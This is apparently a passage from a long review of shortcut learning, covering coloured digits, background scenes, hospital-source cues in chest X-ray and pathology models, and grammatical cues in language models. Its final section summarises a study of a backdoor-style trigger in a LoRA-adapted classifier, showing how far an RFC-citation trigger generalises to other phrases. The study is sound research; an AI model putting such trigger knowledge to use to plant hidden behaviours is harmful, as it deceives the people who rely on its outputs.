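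Without neutral images, accuracy is 17% instead of 53% on new colours, and 21% instead of 45% on new scenes. The comparison is rough, because Bassi and colleagues trained different networks and included 0 as a tenth digit, but the differences are large. Networks evidently learn a good deal about the intended feature from neutral images, and can still use some of what they learned when the colour changes.

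Neutral images can't be the whole reason networks rely less on new colours. On digits, measured accuracy exceeds the prediction by nearly the same amount without neutral images (6.8 points) as with them (7.8 points). On scenes the excess does shrink, from between 8 and 10 points to about 4. The network trained on fully biased digits never needed shape, and it got almost nothing right in swapped colours. But to reach 16.9% accuracy in new colours, shape must have decided at least 7.7% of its answers. So the network had learned something about shape, which the class colours had been overriding. The linear classifier with an embedding also relied less on colour when the digit was green.

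### A new object in a familiar colour

In one test, Ahmed and colleagues held out the digit 0 and compared the network's confidence on 0s in class colours with its confidence on familiar digits in new colours. A network that had learned shapes should be less confident about the 0s.

They ranked the images from least to most confident and computed the average precision, which is 100% if all the 0s come first. One image in ten was a 0, so a random ranking would score about 10%. The ordinarily trained network scored 7.7%, so it tended to be more confident about a digit it had never seen than about a familiar digit in an unfamiliar colour. With objects on plain colours and motorcycles left out of training, the score was 5.5%, close to the worst possible score of about 5.2%. That network was more confident about almost every motorcycle on a class colour than about the boats and zebras on new colours.

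This agrees with the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found. It also shows that when a network had learned a shortcut, its confidence depended far more on whether the colour was familiar than on whether the object was.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds whose backgrounds mostly match the type of bird, and then tested them on scenery with no bird in it. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as water birds and 80.7% of the land scenes as land birds. A familiar background was usually enough to produce the shortcut's answer, even when the intended feature, the bird, was missing.

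### Removing the shortcut

In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the neutral images, giving those digits the class colours of other digits, so that some 3s were blue and some 8s red. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 85.1% on digits in new colours and from 38.7% to 97.6% on digits in swapped colours. It fell by less than a percentage point on digits in matched colours.

After the recolouring, the network scored 12.5 points higher on swapped colours than on new ones, partly because it had trained on such pairings. The formula never gives a lower score for new colours than for swapped ones if s and a stay the same, so something else must have lowered the score on new colours. The network probably recognised shapes less well in them. The recolouring had left it with nine training colours instead of nineteen, and so less practice at ignoring colour in general. A network can therefore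 lose most of its shortcut and still do noticeably worse on unseen values, for a reason largely unrelated to the shortcut.

Recolouring requires knowing the spurious feature and being able to edit it, so Ahmed and colleagues also tried methods that work with the original images. These methods depend on identifying which images follow the shortcut, which a small helper network estimates after one pass through the training data. The network divides the images of each class into two groups, using the split that best exposes the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. The split was about 97% correct for digits, 98% for objects on colours, and 80% for scenes.

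Training then continues with an added penalty. In predictive group invariance (PGI), which Ahmed and colleagues propose, the penalty grows as the classifier's average predicted probabilities for a class differ more between the two groups. A classifier that relies on colour classifies the red 3s correctly and with high confidence but the neutral ones with low confidence, so its penalty is large. One that relies on shape gives similar predictions for both groups. The table compares PGI with two older methods: invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed, and feature matching, which makes the network's internal features similar across groups within each class.

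| Training | Digits: unseen / swapped | Objects on colours: unseen / swapped | Objects on scenes: unseen / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3 / 38.7 | 26.8 / 1.1 | 45.3 / 29.2 |
| IRM | 63.2 / 55.2 | 32.3 / 2.1 | 45.2 / 28.8 |
| Feature matching | 97.2 / 97.9 | 55.0 / 27.4 | 49.4 / 35.9 |
| PGI | 98.6 / 98.5 | 55.6 / 51.6 | 46.1 / 36.3 |

PGI nearly solves the digit task. On plain backgrounds, it doubles unseen accuracy but lowers matched accuracy by 12 points. On scenes, it raises unseen accuracy by less than a point and lowers matched accuracy by 6 points.

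The poorer split on scenes explains little of this, since unseen accuracy was still only 48.1% when the researchers gave PGI the true groups. The objects themselves are recognisable. Bassi and colleagues trained a network on the same kind of cut-out objects with random noise behind them, so that it had to rely on the object, and it got 71.4% right. One possible reason the penalties fell some 20 points short of this is that a scene mixes textures and shapes, which makes it harder to tell apart from the object than a flat colour is.

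These results also depend on how Ahmed and colleagues set the strength of the penalty. They chose it by checking accuracy on a separate set of images, half in another batch of new colours and half in swapped ones. When they used only matched images, PGI's accuracy on new digit colours fell from 98.6% to 63.6%. When they used only images in new colours, it was 98.2%. So a developer needs some images outside the training colours to tune on, but these don't have to include the exact colours the classifier will meet later.

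Bassi and colleagues avoided both requirements by having one network learn from another. They trained a "teacher" on randomly coloured digits, then a "student" on only fully biased ones. The student was trained to reproduce the teacher's heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a decision. It reached 98.2% on new colours and 98.3% on swapped ones. On scenes, with the noise-background network as the teacher, a student reached 71.0% and 69.2%. Copying only the teacher's outputs worked less well (92.6% and 87.3% on digits), because a student can match those outputs on biased images by using colour. The method requires a teacher without the shortcut, but it shows that a network can learn from images that all fit the shortcut without adopting it.

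### More colours in training

The results on recoloured digits suggested that a network needs practice with many colours to ignore colour in general. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (Del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of colours in training. The model takes a computer-generated picture of cubes, cylinders and spheres, along with a description of it, and fills in a word missing from the description, such as the shape of the small red object. In training, cubes and cylinders each appear in only some of the colours. In the test, each of these two shapes appears in the colours that were withheld from it.

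| Training colours | Shape accuracy, familiar pairings | Shape accuracy, new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

With 8 colours, the model scores far below the 33% expected from guessing among three shapes, so colour overrides shape almost completely. More pictures of the same kind don't help. Accuracy on new pairings of colour and shape was 2.1% with an eighth of the data and 0.6% with all of it. With 216 colours, a quarter of the data was enough to reach 81.0%.

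Del Río and colleagues expected that more colours would make it harder to memorise every pairing of colour and shape, so the model would learn the two separately. Marty and colleagues saw a similar effect with their random watermarks. More colours do not help simply because the model runs out of capacity to memorise the pairings, since shrinking the 8-colour model did not improve it and enlarging the 216-colour model made it slightly better. How much colour reveals about shape also matters, and it reveals less when cubes and cylinders share more colours. But when colour was similarly informative across datasets, models trained with more colours still did better.

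Randomly shifting hues during training is an easier way to add variety, but it helped only when the training colours were already varied. It raised accuracy on new pairings from 48.5% to as much as 63.8% with 64 colours, and had no useful effect with 8.

All of these are swapped tests, because every test colour had appeared in training on some other shape. The 216-colour model would probably also cope with unseen colours, simply because every colour is close to one it was trained on. The 216 colours combine six levels each of red, green and blue, spaced 51 units apart, so no colour is more than about 44 units from one of them. Under Ahmed and colleagues' 50-unit rule, such a model has no unseen colours left. Adding values to the training data can weaken the shortcut, but it also fills the gaps in which an unseen value could lie. A grid can fill those gaps for colour, which has three dimensions,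 but not for background scenes.

### Models trained on web images

Large vision-language models learn from so many captioned images that researchers can rarely be sure a colour or background is new to a model. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own CLIP models, controlling which visual styles each model saw and with which classes. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and they classify an image by picking the class whose description fits best. The researchers then tested all the models on sketches of the same set of classes.

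| Training images besides natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% |

The model classified sketches slightly less accurately after training on sketches of other classes than after training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If all training sketches show one set of classes, the model may learn that a sketch must belong to one of them. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that weren't among the possible answers, so that linking sketches to those classes could do no harm. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points. The third and fourth rows therefore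 reflect two opposing effects. Training on sketches helps the model recognise what they show, but linking sketches to the wrong classes lowers accuracy by about as much or more.

As in Ahmed and colleagues' data, the models scored higher with the unseen value than with the misleading one, but only by two points, and for clip art the difference disappeared (27.4% and 27.6%). Comparing the first two rows is more useful. Training on other styles raised accuracy on a completely new one by more than 10 points, much as extra colours helped in del Río and colleagues' experiments. But the models failed on quick line doodles even with every other style in training.

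*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests two pretrained classifiers on pictures of fruit and finds that a learned association loses much of its influence when the feature values are unusual. When a picture contains two fruits in their natural colours, both models often give one fruit the colour that is typical of the other. With fruits in unnatural colours, this error largely vanishes, and correct answers outnumber the mix-ups. The colours themselves were hardly new to the models, but the usual pairing of fruit and colour was missing, and without it the models relied on what was in the picture.

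Most recent tests on backgrounds use familiar backgrounds in new combinations. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on the worst-scoring group in Waterbirds, after training in which every bird matched its background. Its method first trains the image encoder on synthetic pictures, so that it represents an object the same way on any background. That accuracy is far higher than the 9.8% that Bassi and colleagues' ordinary network got on swapped scenes, but Waterbirds has only two classes, and its test backgrounds are still land and water. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on top of large pretrained models averaged only 53.6% on Spawrious, a harder benchmark with shifted backgrounds, even with the full training set.

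In tests on natural photographs, it is also hard to show that the background causes the errors. The CounterAnimals benchmark sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy, and takes the hard set to represent unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy alone can't show that the background is responsible, because an animal on an unusual background may also be small, half hidden or in an odd pose. The paper instead introduces a dataset of controlled variants and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP.

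### New classes and new shortcuts

A pretrained model often has to classify things that its developers did not adapt it to. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines how spurious features affect accuracy in that case. It studies methods that adapt CLIP to a task using a few images and written attributes of each class. For a mountain bike, a language model might list wheels and a handle, but also spurious attributes such as trees and road. Fewer than 7% of the attributes were spurious. When the researchers removed them by hand, average accuracy on classes outside the adaptation data rose from 65.3% to 67.7% with one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% with another. Accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose by less than half a percentage point.

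So links that do almost no harm on familiar classes can do more on new ones. Trees and roads are hardly new to CLIP, so this isn't evidence about unseen values. It is closer to the case of the red 9, except that here the new class is among the possible answers.

Tian and colleagues also picked out test images without the spurious attributes, such as a boat with no water in view. With one adaptation method, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, fell from 72.5% on the whole test set to 63.1% on these images. For aircraft types, it fell from 39.7% to 21.4%. Such photographs may be harder for other reasons, so the drop alone doesn't prove a shortcut. But when the researchers also trained the model to distinguish each class from pictures of its spurious attributes, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the selected ImageNet images and 1.4 points on the whole set. This larger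 gain on the selected images would be expected if the attributes caused a good part of the drop.

A model might also learn to resist shortcuts in general, including ones that were absent from its training. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from real photographs, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. On these photographs, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% was to be expected, because the photographs came from questions it had got wrong, but the other 14 models did badly too.

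The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on synthetic pictures of some of the cues and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They conclude that the model had learned to pay attention to the whole scene. Fine-tuning also lowered performance on ordinary questions by 14%.

That loss points to another possible explanation. In all the fine-tuning pictures, the answer suggested by the misleading cue was wrong, so a model could do well by identifying the answer that the most obvious cue suggests and choosing a different one. This would be a new shortcut, and a case of transfer by rule, because it would apply equally well to an umbrella or a pair of ski poles. It would also lead to mistakes on ordinary questions, where an open umbrella usually does mean rain. Pictures with the held-out cues in which the obvious answer is correct would distinguish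 the two explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should get them right, while one that had learned to reject the obvious answer should get them wrong.

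## What happens when the shortcut is the hospital and the hospital is new?

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, and disease is rarely equally common at all of them. A hospital that mostly X-rays inpatients too ill to leave the ward will have more pneumonia in its images than one that X-rays outpatients. In a dataset that pools the two, the hospital is a spurious feature, because a network that can tell where an X-ray came from can predict pneumonia fairly well without using anything in the lungs.

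Networks can identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one network only to identify the source, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's.

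Some clues to the hospital are easy to spot, such as the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, which often differ between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network was detecting small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

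A hospital that contributed no training images is an unseen value. But the network receives only pixels, so images from a new hospital can resemble those from a known one. This similarity may depend mainly on the X-ray machine. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) grouped X-rays by how similar their internal features were in a network that detects COVID-19. The groups matched the three makes of machine. Images from two hospitals with the same Fujifilm model ended up together, while images with and without COVID-19 did not separate. For such a network, a new hospital with a familiar machine may differ little from a hospital in the training data.

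### What the AUC measures

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The network gives each image a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

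Suppose the network's hospital shortcut adds a fixed amount to the score of every Mount Sinai image. The AUC among Mount Sinai patients doesn't change, because their order stays the same. In a test set that pools Mount Sinai with the NIH, the same addition raises Mount Sinai patients relative to NIH patients, which raises the AUC if Mount Sinai patients are more often sick.

Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where the rate was 34.2%, than at the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%), so about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, along with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that uses no medical information and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is right when the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, which is true of 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs. Another 25% of pairs come from the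 same hospital and tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, which would look respectable in a published paper. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested the detectors on other patients from those two systems and on images from Indiana, which they did not use for training. These are the AUCs.

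| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at Indiana. A drop like this has at least three possible explanations. The shortcut may have stopped helping, because identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all come from the same one. It may have added errors, because some of the new images resemble those from a training hospital and the network shifted their scores to match. Or the new hospital may have different patients or label its images differently, in which case a network without the shortcut would also have done worse there.

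| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The shortcut stopped helping | The AUC at the new hospital is similar to the AUC within each training hospital |
| The shortcut misfired | A stronger link in training lowers the AUC at the new hospital |
| Patients or labels differ | The AUC drops even for a network that had no link to learn |

The first prediction holds for the network trained on both hospitals. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as those of either training hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test was higher, at 0.931, because about three quarters of the pairs compare a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH one. The network must have ranked nearly all of those pairs correctly to reach that figure.

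With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the healthy patients in the pooled test but only 23% at Indiana. It also cleared only 23% when tested on NIH patients alone, even though it had trained on NIH images.

The third explanation also has support. Training data from one hospital contains only one value of the spurious feature, so a network trained on it can't learn a link between hospital and pneumonia. Yet the NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those at the other two hospitals, counting an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

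But a single hospital can also contain this kind of shortcut. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines stored images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The networks trained on a single hospital's images may therefore have learned a link between machine and disease that did not hold elsewhere.

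### Changing only the link

Comparing hospitals can't answer the question, because Indiana's cases may have been easier or harder to recognise than the others. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which only the training data changed. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and 5% of each group had pneumonia. The groups differed in how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below is calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate, in the same way as the 0.86 above.

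| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on the pooled test and at Indiana. When the rates differed, it did better on the pooled test and worse at Indiana. The Indiana patients, labels and machines were the same in all five rows, so the third explanation can't account for the differences in the last column. The first explanation can't either, because a shortcut that just stopped helping would leave the Indiana AUC near 0.732.

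Misfiring would explain the lower Indiana AUC. If some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's than others do, the network raises their scores for a reason unrelated to pneumonia, which makes the ranking worse. But the network may also have learned less about pneumonia because the hospital predicted it so well, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's small network learned less about the intended feature. That would also lower the Indiana AUC.

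The evidence for any loss at Indiana is also weaker than the table suggests. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each AUC in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the intervals overlap. The paper's significance tests compare each network's pooled score with its own Indiana score, so they establish that the gap between the two grows, but not that the Indiana score falls.

A more direct check for misfiring would be to train a network to tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images, run it on Indiana's, and see whether the ones it assigns to Mount Sinai also get higher pneumonia scores. Zech and colleagues included Indiana images when they trained their hospital recogniser, so it can't be used for this check. But they found that a network's internal features largely separated Mount Sinai's images from those of the other two hospitals. A pneumonia detector might therefore score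 Indiana's images as if they came from NIH, which would be a lucky mistake because pneumonia was about equally rare at both.

If instead all the new images resembled Mount Sinai's to the same degree, every score would rise together. The AUC would not change, but the network would greatly overestimate each patient's risk, and doctors who used its predicted risks would get many false alarms.

### When each diagnosis has its own source

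In Zech and colleagues' data, both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took COVID-19 images from one collection and other images from another, so the source completely determined the label. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tested what networks learn from such data. They used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 X-rays of patients with other pneumonias from three other collections. They cropped every image to the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows near the edges.

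| Training sources: COVID-19 / other pneumonia | AUC, seen sources | AUC, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Germany / NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Spain / another collection from the same Spanish health system | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 1.00 is suspicious, since radiologists can't reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. The AUC of 0.38 is the clearest sign of misfiring in any of these studies. If the shortcut had only stopped helping, and the network had learned nothing else, the AUC should have been near 0.5. A score well below that means the network ranked many pairs backwards, as it would if the new COVID-19 images looked more like the NIH's images than Germany's.

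Here a shortcut can lower the AUC even when it shifts the score of every image from a source by the same amount, because the unseen images of the two diagnoses also came from different sources. Whether it lowers or raises the AUC depends on which known source each new one resembles. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second network may have learned some real signs of disease, since its AUC of 0.63 in the second row is better than chance. It may also have learned a shortcut that happened to raise the AUC on the new sources, and they acknowledge that source-specific clues can carry over.

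The American COVID-19 collection is the one unseen source with reported accuracy. The network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images classified 88% of its images correctly, and the one trained on German images classified 68% correctly. These figures can't show how well either network tells the two diseases apart, because every patient in the collection had COVID-19. A network that labeled every image COVID-19 would have scored 100%.

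Ben Ahmed and colleagues also trained the first network further on 80 COVID-19 images and 80 pneumonia images from two of the unseen sources, which improved its accuracy on those sources. But the COVID-19 images again all came from one source and the pneumonia images from the other, so the network could have improved by learning two more links between source and label. Heatmaps of the regions it relied on were inconclusive. The researchers write that X-rays of the same patients from two different sources would help settle the question.

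### A drop with no shortcut to carry over

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues designed their study so that the network had no link between hospital and diagnosis to learn. They trained it on 300 X-rays from one Spanish hospital, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine. Half the images in every training and test set showed COVID-19, and the same criteria determined the labels at both hospitals, so neither disease rates nor labelling standards changed at test time.

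| Test images | Fall in AUC from the training hospital |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 9.8 points |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 18.9 points |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 33.5 points |

On the General Electric images, the network did no better than chance. That machine converts X-ray intensity to brightness linearly, whereas the other two use a logarithm, so the same lung looks different in its images. The drop is too large to be sampling error, even with only 94 images in each test set.

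The network evidently failed to recognise the disease in an unfamiliar kind of image, much as Nagarajan and colleagues' networks failed when a meaningless line in a photograph got brighter. The third explanation should therefore include machines as well as patients and labels. The result also weakens any argument that infers a shortcut only from a drop in performance at a new hospital, because this drop was nearly three times as large as the one in Zech and colleagues' study, from 0.931 to 0.815.

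### Do current models still encode the hospital?

Two recent papers on chest X-rays describe the same problems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that classifiers can still identify which public dataset an X-ray came from, and that models pick up dataset-specific text markers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four large datasets in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset.

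Average scores can also hide failures at a new hospital. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a study in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there was high.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the colours differ between medical centres. Many pathology systems now build on *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on unlabelled tissue images. A foundation model turns each image into an embedding, and developers train small classifiers on those embeddings. If the embeddings encode which centre an image came from, every classifier trained on them could use that information as a shortcut.

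De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on tissue from five centres and five types of cancer. Simple classifiers trained on the models' embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. The researchers also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours with the wrong label would have come from the same centre as the image. For one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. All five centres appeared in training, so the study shows that the embeddings contain the information needed for a shortcut, but not what happens at a sixth centre.

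Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found more variation between models in a larger study of 20, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On lymph-node tissue from two centres, the centre could be identified from the embeddings with 91% to 100% accuracy. On two other collections, with three and four centres, accuracy ranged from 48% to 94%, depending on the model.

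Encoding the centre does no harm if the disease has more influence on the embedding, so Grisi and colleagues measured which of the two dominates. For each image, they compared A, the average distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue class from another centre, with B, the average distance to the five nearest images of a different class from the same centre. Their margin is

(B − A) / (B + A),

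which is positive if tissue class matters more than centre. On the lymph-node images, the typical margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models. But every model had some images for which the centre mattered more, from 9% of them in the best case to 99% in the worst.

They then tested whether classifiers would rely on this by training simple ones on the embeddings while gradually strengthening the link between centre and diagnosis, from no link to a perfect one. They kept the amount of data and the overall frequency of each diagnosis and centre fixed, and tested the classifiers on balanced sets of images from the training centres and from new ones. The table shows the average change in above-chance accuracy as the link got stronger, for four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue.

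| Model | Training centres | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

Each figure compares a model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same test images when there was no link, so patients, labels and scanners can't explain the change. Under the accuracy formula used for coloured digits, the loss equals s, the share of images the shortcut decides. On that reading, three of the four models relied less on the centre when it was new, as Ahmed and colleagues' networks did with new colours. But MOOZY's gain doesn't fit the formula, and the new centre supplied only 324 slides, so the figures are rough.

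Prov-GigaPath also shows how much the third explanation can matter. Even with no link between hospital and label in the training data, its accuracy at the new centre was 54.8%, where guessing would give 50%, so it had little accuracy left to lose to a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues similarly warn that losses at unseen centres reflect both reliance on the shortcut and ordinary difficulty in transferring to new images.

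Developers can reduce how strongly a model encodes an image's source. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses images of the same tissue under 13 staining methods and seven scanners to train models to give matching locations similar embeddings whatever the stain or scanner. The paper's robustness index counts near neighbours of the same class from another centre and near neighbours of another class from the same centre, then gives the first group's share of the total. Across seven models, the index rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, with almost no change in how well the embeddings separated tissue classes.

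For part of that evaluation, the researchers held two scanners and three stains out of training, then asked each model to find the matching location among 256 candidates. When the scanner changed, success rates rose from 75–98% to over 99%. When the stain changed, they rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue had appeared in training, so this was an easier test than a new hospital with new patients. Still, the models had learned to ignore differences between scanners, even scanners they had never encountered, much as training on many colours helped networks ignore new ones.

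## How far does a language model stretch a learned cue to new wording?

A language model has learned a *cue* when it associates an answer or behaviour with a particular word, phrase or context in its prompt. New wording usually keeps something of the cue, such as some of its words, its grammar or its topic. Whether the new wording counts as an unseen value depends on which of these the model learned to use.

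In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which grammar was the cue. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of Wikipedia facts and gave each subject area, such as country, birthplace or genre, its own sequence of parts of speech. A training sentence in the country pattern might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples, then tested whether the models still supplied the second name in a pair when the wording changed.

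The researchers tested five wordings, which they illustrate with a simpler question about Paris. They tried each wording in the pattern for the fact's own area and in the pattern for another area, so a fact about a country might appear in the pattern for genres. These are the accuracies of the 7B model, which has about seven billion parameters.

| Wording | Illustration | Own pattern | Another area's pattern | Difference |
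|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% | 41 points |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% | 48 points |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% | 41 points |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% | −5 points |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The model had linked the subject area to the sentence's structure. It hadn't simply memorised pairs such as Paris and France, since those are the same in both columns. The link carried over fully to synonyms. It also carried over to antonyms, although these change or destroy the meaning.

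With random words, the area's own pattern gave no advantage, although sentences such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same parts of speech in the same order as the original question. So the grammatical pattern alone was not enough. The advantage also depended on something that synonyms and antonyms leave in place, perhaps some of the surrounding words or the sentence's fluency.

Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the pattern, which makes them the closest of the five to an unseen value. Accuracy on them still differed by 12 points depending on which area the original pattern belonged to, so some of the link carried over. The difference was 41 points for the exact wording. For the 1B model, the differences were 9 points for paraphrases and 51 for the exact wording, and for the 13B model they were 34 and 54. Shaib and colleagues note that larger models cope better with paraphrases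 within an area, where accuracy rises from 53% at 1B to 84% at 13B. Some of that gain may come from the shortcut reaching further, since the 13B model got only 50% right when the paraphrased pattern belonged to another area.

It is debatable how spurious this cue was. The researchers deliberately made every sentence say only that two things are associated. When a person had a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, only the pattern indicated which fact to supply, so a model that used it was not ignoring better evidence.

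Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets, switching to a pattern from another area lowered its accuracy from 85% to 48% with synonyms and from 59% to 24% with paraphrases, so the link affected paraphrases almost as much as synonyms. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by only 15 points with synonyms and 5 points with paraphrases.

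### Which part of the cue did the model learn?

A model that learns to respond to a phrase may have learned only one part of it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied a small classifier that sorted messages into two classes. It had learned to link one class with citations of a section of a particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle put 42 phrases in front of messages from the other class and counted how often the classifier chose the class linked with the citation.

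| Phrase before the message | Tied answer |
|---|---|
| The citation from training | 100% |
| The same citation with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another body's standard, with a section number | 17% |
| Another body's standard, without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
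| Random rare phrases | 3% |

A citation of ISO 27001, an international security standard, can have exactly the same form as an RFC citation and serves much the same purpose in a sentence. Lelle had expected the classifier to learn that general form, but it had learned the word "RFC" followed by a number. Another RFC was hardly a new value for this classifier, because the part it relied on was still there. The link barely carried over to ISO citations, which were new to it. The 17% is still well above the 3% for random phrases, which suggests a little transfer by resemblance.

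The link also extended to more wordings as it grew stronger. In a version of the classifier that had only partly learned the link, the original citation produced the tied answer 53% of the time, while other RFCs produced it 26% of the time. Lelle suggests that the classifier first learned something close to the literal phrase and later shifted to the single word.

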